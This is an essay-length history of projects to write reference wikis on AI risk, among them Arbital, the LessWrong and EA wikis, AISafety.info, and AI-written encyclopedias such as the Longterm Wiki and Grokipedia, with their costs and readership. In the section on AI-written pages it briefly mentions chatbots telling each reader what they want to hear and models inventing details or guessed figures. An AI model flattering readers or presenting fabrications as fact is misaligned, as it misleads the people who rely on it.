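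Neither Muehlhauser nor the institute seems to have published a reason for dropping the wiki, and a later visitor to the thread asked why, "after all these years", nobody had built it. Lack of money was probably one reason. Singularity University, a Californian education company, had bought the institute's yearly conference, but most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for friendly AI researchers and could not pay for other programmes. Donors were impatient for research, and Muehlhauser had wanted to shift towards it since he took charge.

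Muehlhauser explained the change of direction in a discussion with Karnofsky and others in October 2013. The discussion appears in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. At the start of 2013 Muehlhauser had moved his attention from strategy to technical research. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some strategic questions would become clear only to people trying to design a friendly AI. Academics also responded better to technical work, and other groups, including Bostrom's, had taken on strategy and community-building.

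In 2012 Muehlhauser hoped the wiki would attract people of exceptional mathematical ability, but by 2013 he had found that technical problems attracted them more easily than strategy did. He still wanted them to understand the strategic picture, so he was starting a reading group for some attendees of the institute's research workshops. They would read *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had nearly finished.

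## Later attempts: Arbital, the LessWrong wiki and pages written by AI

### Arbital

In the summer of 2014, Yudkowsky told Alexei Andreev, a programmer, about an idea for software that would map out knowledge. Andreev looked up earlier projects of this kind, found "a huge graveyard" of them and turned him down. Six months later, Andreev was short of ideas for a startup and changed his mind. In January 2015, the two began building Arbital, a website for linked explanations.

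Arbital resembles Muehlhauser's proposal, and Yudkowsky's ideas were important to both, but there is no sign that the proposal led to Arbital. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) recounts the project's history without mentioning Muehlhauser's wiki, and GreaterWrong lists no posts after 2012 that link to *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*.

Each Arbital page explained one concept and could have other pages as "requisites", which were either concepts the reader had to know already or concepts the page taught. Suppose a reader wanted to learn Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In principle, the software could start from that page, work back through everything it required, leave out what the reader already knew and put the remaining pages in order, so readers with different backgrounds would get different sequences.

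Readers of Muehlhauser's wiki would have had to find their own way from one article to the next. Arbital promised modular pages that could also be read in a fixed order, like a paper. Andreev found modular explanations very hard to write, and doubly so when they also had to form a coherent sequence. His team spent a long time adjusting about 30 pages to make the system work, although it needed more pages.

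Arbital's main subject was going to be AI safety, but the founders reasoned that few people would use or trust a site on that subject alone, especially if Yudkowsky had written most of it. In 2016 they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics, which they hoped would earn the site a general reputation. That August they raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky.

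At its busiest, Arbital had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. To show what the site could do, Yudkowsky wrote a new guide to Bayes' rule, and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, wrote one to logarithms. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped or Yudkowsky just wrote well. To find out, the team would have had to give some readers the same text in a fixed order.

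Later in 2016 the team gave up on explanations and tried to improve online debate, with pages that each stated a claim and let readers vote on its probability. Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017, and his two colleagues left after the three disagreed about what to do next. Andreev spent the rest of the year working on a blogging platform, burned out again and closed the company.

### Why so few people wrote for Arbital

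Andreev concluded that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but almost nobody would spend the time to write them. He had found the same with debates. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), he recalled that people were enthusiastic about the plan, and that it took him a while to realise they imagined somebody else doing the writing.

One person he had invited to write about mathematics explained in the comments on the postmortem why they never did. They enjoyed answering questions on Math StackExchange, where each question gave them a topic and showed where the reader was confused, and the person asking thanked them for the answer. An Arbital page offered none of this. Contributing a few pages to a sequence would have meant relying on other people's explanations without having checked them, and adopting their framing of the subject. Writing a whole sequence alone would have meant keeping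 all the earlier pages in mind while imagining many possible readers.

So the modular format that Muehlhauser recommended to help readers makes more work for authors, although his budget left them some time for it.

Several commenters thought the team could have discovered the shortage of writers much sooner. One with startup experience suggested quick tests, such as asking people to write before there was a site, or coding a few pages by hand in a week and watching how people read them. A reply that seems to be Yudkowsky's said that his design included incentives for writers, but the team ran out of time to build them, and that he had never predicted that the versions they did build would attract many users. The critics' tests would still have shown how much depended on those incentives.

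Others complained that the site had kept them out. By default, a visitor could only "propose" a comment, which the page's owner had to approve. Andreev admitted that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, though he was not sure when or how.

But Wikipedia depends on volunteers too. A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter argued in the same thread that it is written by a dedicated community rather than by passing visitors who click "edit", and that members gain recognition, responsibility and real power over what the public reads. Andreev replied that one part-time colleague had worked on Arbital's community, but largely agreed that the project had neglected that work.

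Arbital's experience supports Muehlhauser's view that volunteers alone could not build a wiki. It is weaker evidence about his plan, because Arbital's writers were unpaid and its team put most of its effort into software, whereas he meant to spend most of his money on writers.

Arbital also produced something close to what Muehlhauser had wanted. While the others worked on mathematics and debate, Yudkowsky kept writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One reader of the postmortem thought these pages were better than *Superintelligence* and almost any other resource for giving someone a concrete understanding of AI safety. But hardly anyone knew about them, and another reader who searched LessWrong's main site for links to Arbital found none.

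These pages support Muehlhauser's claim that valuable reasoning existed but had not been written down. They also support Wei Dai's objection, because Yudkowsky, not a paid assistant, wrote them. In 2018 Andreev said that if he ever returned to this work, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety.

### The LessWrong wiki after 2012

The LessWrong wiki is the only project with a documented link to the proposal, because the institute expanded it in 2012 as a first step. The wiki then declined along with the site. In 2016 the wiki's own page *History of Less Wrong* reported that the community was far less active and that the wiki had "low traction". Some pages went out of date. In 2020 Ruby, a member of the team that had rebuilt LessWrong, added a warning to *rationalist movement*, LessWrong's page about the community around the site, because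 nobody had properly edited it since December 2017.

The old wiki still had about 2,000 page views a day in 2020, many times Arbital's peak traffic. A wiki that people read but no longer edit can do more harm than one that nobody visits, because new readers keep encountering its mistakes.

That year LessWrong moved 573 pages, with 266,000 words, to its new site. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists them all. By a rough count, nearly nine in ten of Muehlhauser's 111 titles appear there under the same or a similar name, including "AGI Sputnik Moment" and the "5 and 10 Problem". The pages were short, though, averaging about 460 words.

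The new site combined wiki pages with tags, which are labels that members attach to posts. A tag's page explains the subject and lists relevant posts underneath, so it keeps gaining material even if nobody revises the explanation. Ruby turned 76 of the old pages into new tags and merged 111 with existing tags. The other 386 stayed as plain wiki pages, often because the concept was too minor or overlapped with another one. About half of the titles from Muehlhauser's list were in this last group. The software did much of the transfer, but the team and its volunteers still spent dozens of hours tidying up.

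### Lenses and the question of whose edits to accept

LessWrong also imported Arbital's pages in February 2025. They included roughly a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky, nearly as many as the entire old wiki. The import included "lenses", an Arbital feature that lets one page have several versions. Readers see one version first and can switch to another, which may be simpler, more technical, or written by someone who disagrees.

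Lenses offer a way out of the dispute that one of the wiki's supporters foresaw in 2012 over the page on Yudkowsky. Instead of the editors having to accept or refuse a critic's edit to a single text, the critic can write a rival version while the editors keep their own. Lenses also help an author who dislikes someone else's framing of the subject, which was one of the invited writer's complaints about Arbital.

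Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, has proposed a similar wiki in which each page has a "consensus" entry alongside other versions. He stopped editing Wikipedia partly because other editors kept removing quotations and amusing details he valued. But on the wiki he proposes, someone would still have to decide which version of a page appears first, and many readers would probably never open another. Under Muehlhauser's plan, the institute would have made that decision.

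### Two projects with paid writers

Two later projects paid people to write, so they are closer tests of Muehlhauser's budget than Arbital was. Both resemble the wiki he proposed, though neither seems to have drawn on his proposal.

The EA Wiki covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) examined the wiki's first grants, totaling $51,200. Pablo Stafforini, who led the project, and Max Daniel, who had recommended one of the grants, commissioned the evaluation and reviewed it before publication. In his recommendation, Daniel had named the LessWrong wiki and Arbital among earlier projects that provided "only limited value".

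By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, volunteers had written 18,000, and the rest came from an older site. Dividing the grants by Stafforini's published words gives about 79 cents a word, which Sempere considered cheap for specialised writing. At that rate, the $4,160 that Muehlhauser allowed for an article would have bought about 5,300 words, so his estimate was not too high if he wanted long articles.

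The readership was more worrying. In a year the wiki had about 68,600 page views, and people spent some 1,800 hours on it. Stafforini spent between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year working on it. Sempere disliked exchanging Stafforini's hours for readers' hours, since Stafforini was probably more experienced than most of his readers. The 2012 budget would have paid for about 27,400 hours of writing, and readers as active as the EA Wiki's would have taken fifteen years to spend that many hours on the result. Reading time is a crude measure of usefulness, though. Sempere points out that Google saves people a great deal of time even though they spend very little time on it.

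The EA Wiki also hoped to attract volunteers and organised an editing festival for them. Among the people Sempere counted, Stafforini and Michael Aird had made about nine in ten of the edits, and more than a hundred participants had made none. The volunteers' share of the text barely changed afterwards, and the Metaculus forecasting question *By 2023, what fraction of total content published on the Effective Altruism Wiki* (2021) resolved at 16.9%. Yet the wiki grew almost three times as fast as LessWrong's over a similar period, according to the result of Metaculus' *By 2023, how fast will the Effective Altruism Wiki have grown* (2021). Paying someone seems to have got pages written. Sempere thought the project probably worth funding, but mainly for what it might become, and saw no "burning need" for it.

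AISafety.info, also called Stampy, answers questions about the risk that AI poses to human existence. Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject, started it. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, was one of the eleven people thanked in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* for their work in 2012. Readers can go directly to the answer to their own objection, as Muehlhauser wanted. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* announced 280 answers in 2023, after two fellowships in which a small team of paid editors improved and extended the material.

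According to aisafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, two funders gave about $100,000 for these writing fellowships, and the site had some 300 answers. That is roughly $330 an answer, although volunteers helped and the money also paid for hundreds of unfinished drafts. The answers are introductions and summaries, so the figure is more useful for estimating the cost of the dozen or so summary pages that one commenter had preferred in 2012 than the cost of Muehlhauser's articles. The site had 15,000 visitors in 30 days, though Kaas warned that this was a poor guide to the longer term.

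Keeping the project going was harder. In a later appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, Stampy's AI Safety Info put its usual spending at $12,000 a month and the cost of a skeleton crew at $6,000 a month. The reduced budget comes to $72,000 a year, nearly five times the cost of a part-time researcher to maintain Muehlhauser's wiki, though the crew was also making videos and a chatbot. The appeal sought $40,000 and had raised $395.

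### Pages written by AI

By 2025 AI could write a wiki without human writers. *Wikipedia, but written by AIs* (2025), a LessWrong post that links to Andreev's postmortem, proposed an encyclopedia that only AI would edit. Its advantage over a chatbot was that everyone would read the same text, so the AI could not tell each person what they wanted to hear.

Ozzie Gooen built something similar in 2026, called the Longterm Wiki. He founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the small nonprofit that had evaluated the EA Wiki. The Longterm Wiki covers AI risk and the organisations that work on it. Its standpoint is longtermism, the view that it is especially important to improve the distant future. Language models wrote all of it, mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Gooen wanted the pages to be somewhat opinionated and contain many numerical estimates and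 diagrams. He described the wiki as early and experimental.

Gooen put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6 and a better one at $10 to $30. At those prices, 111 basic pages would cost between about $330 and $670, and 111 better ones between $1,110 and $3,330. Muehlhauser had estimated $462,000. A page at $30 costs less than a hundredth of an article in the 2012 budget.

The two prices are for different things, however. Gooen's figures probably cover only the use of the models, not his own time. More importantly, Muehlhauser's price included recovering unpublished arguments from the few people who knew them. A language model can summarise what these people have written, and may well find new arguments, but it cannot report a private view that nobody has recorded. Gooen's models could also draw on fourteen more years of literature, including *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's Arbital pages,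 so people had already done much of the expensive work.

Nobody seems to have published an independent check of the Longterm Wiki's accuracy or a count of its readers. Gooen himself warned that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. That is a serious weakness in a reference work, because readers tend to assume that a precise number has a source.

There is more evidence about AI-written encyclopedias in general. In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). That month, *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Gildersleve thought Grokipedia compared poorly, partly because it lacked many of the features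 through which Wikipedia's readers and editors interact. A writer for the British magazine Prospect found that Grokipedia's entry on him contained an invented subtitle for his first book. He could suggest a correction, but only the chatbot could check and make it.

Language models have improved a lot since late 2025, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a page written now would be wrong. The problem with corrections doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Grokipedia's software must approve the changes critics suggest, just as the institute would have had to under Muehlhauser's plan.

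AI may be more useful for upkeep. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described giving a language model a folder of documents and having it build a private wiki, which it revised whenever he added something. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the journalist Casey Newton describes adopting the method for his reporting. A private wiki is easier to maintain this way than a public one, because its owner chose the sources and is well placed to notice mistakes. But AI could also make a public wiki much cheaper to maintain. Rewriting all 111 pages once a year at Gooen's highest price would cost about $3,300, much less than a part-time researcher, though an expert would still have to check the arguments.

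The project also needs someone to run it. In 2026 Gooen announced that QURI was "moving into maintenance mode". He was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, partly because he felt constrained by his computing budget and partly because he had become more concerned that powerful AI might arrive soon. QURI would have no full-time employees, but it had enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. Gooen listed three programs that it would keep running and two that it would close, and the Longterm Wiki was on neither list.
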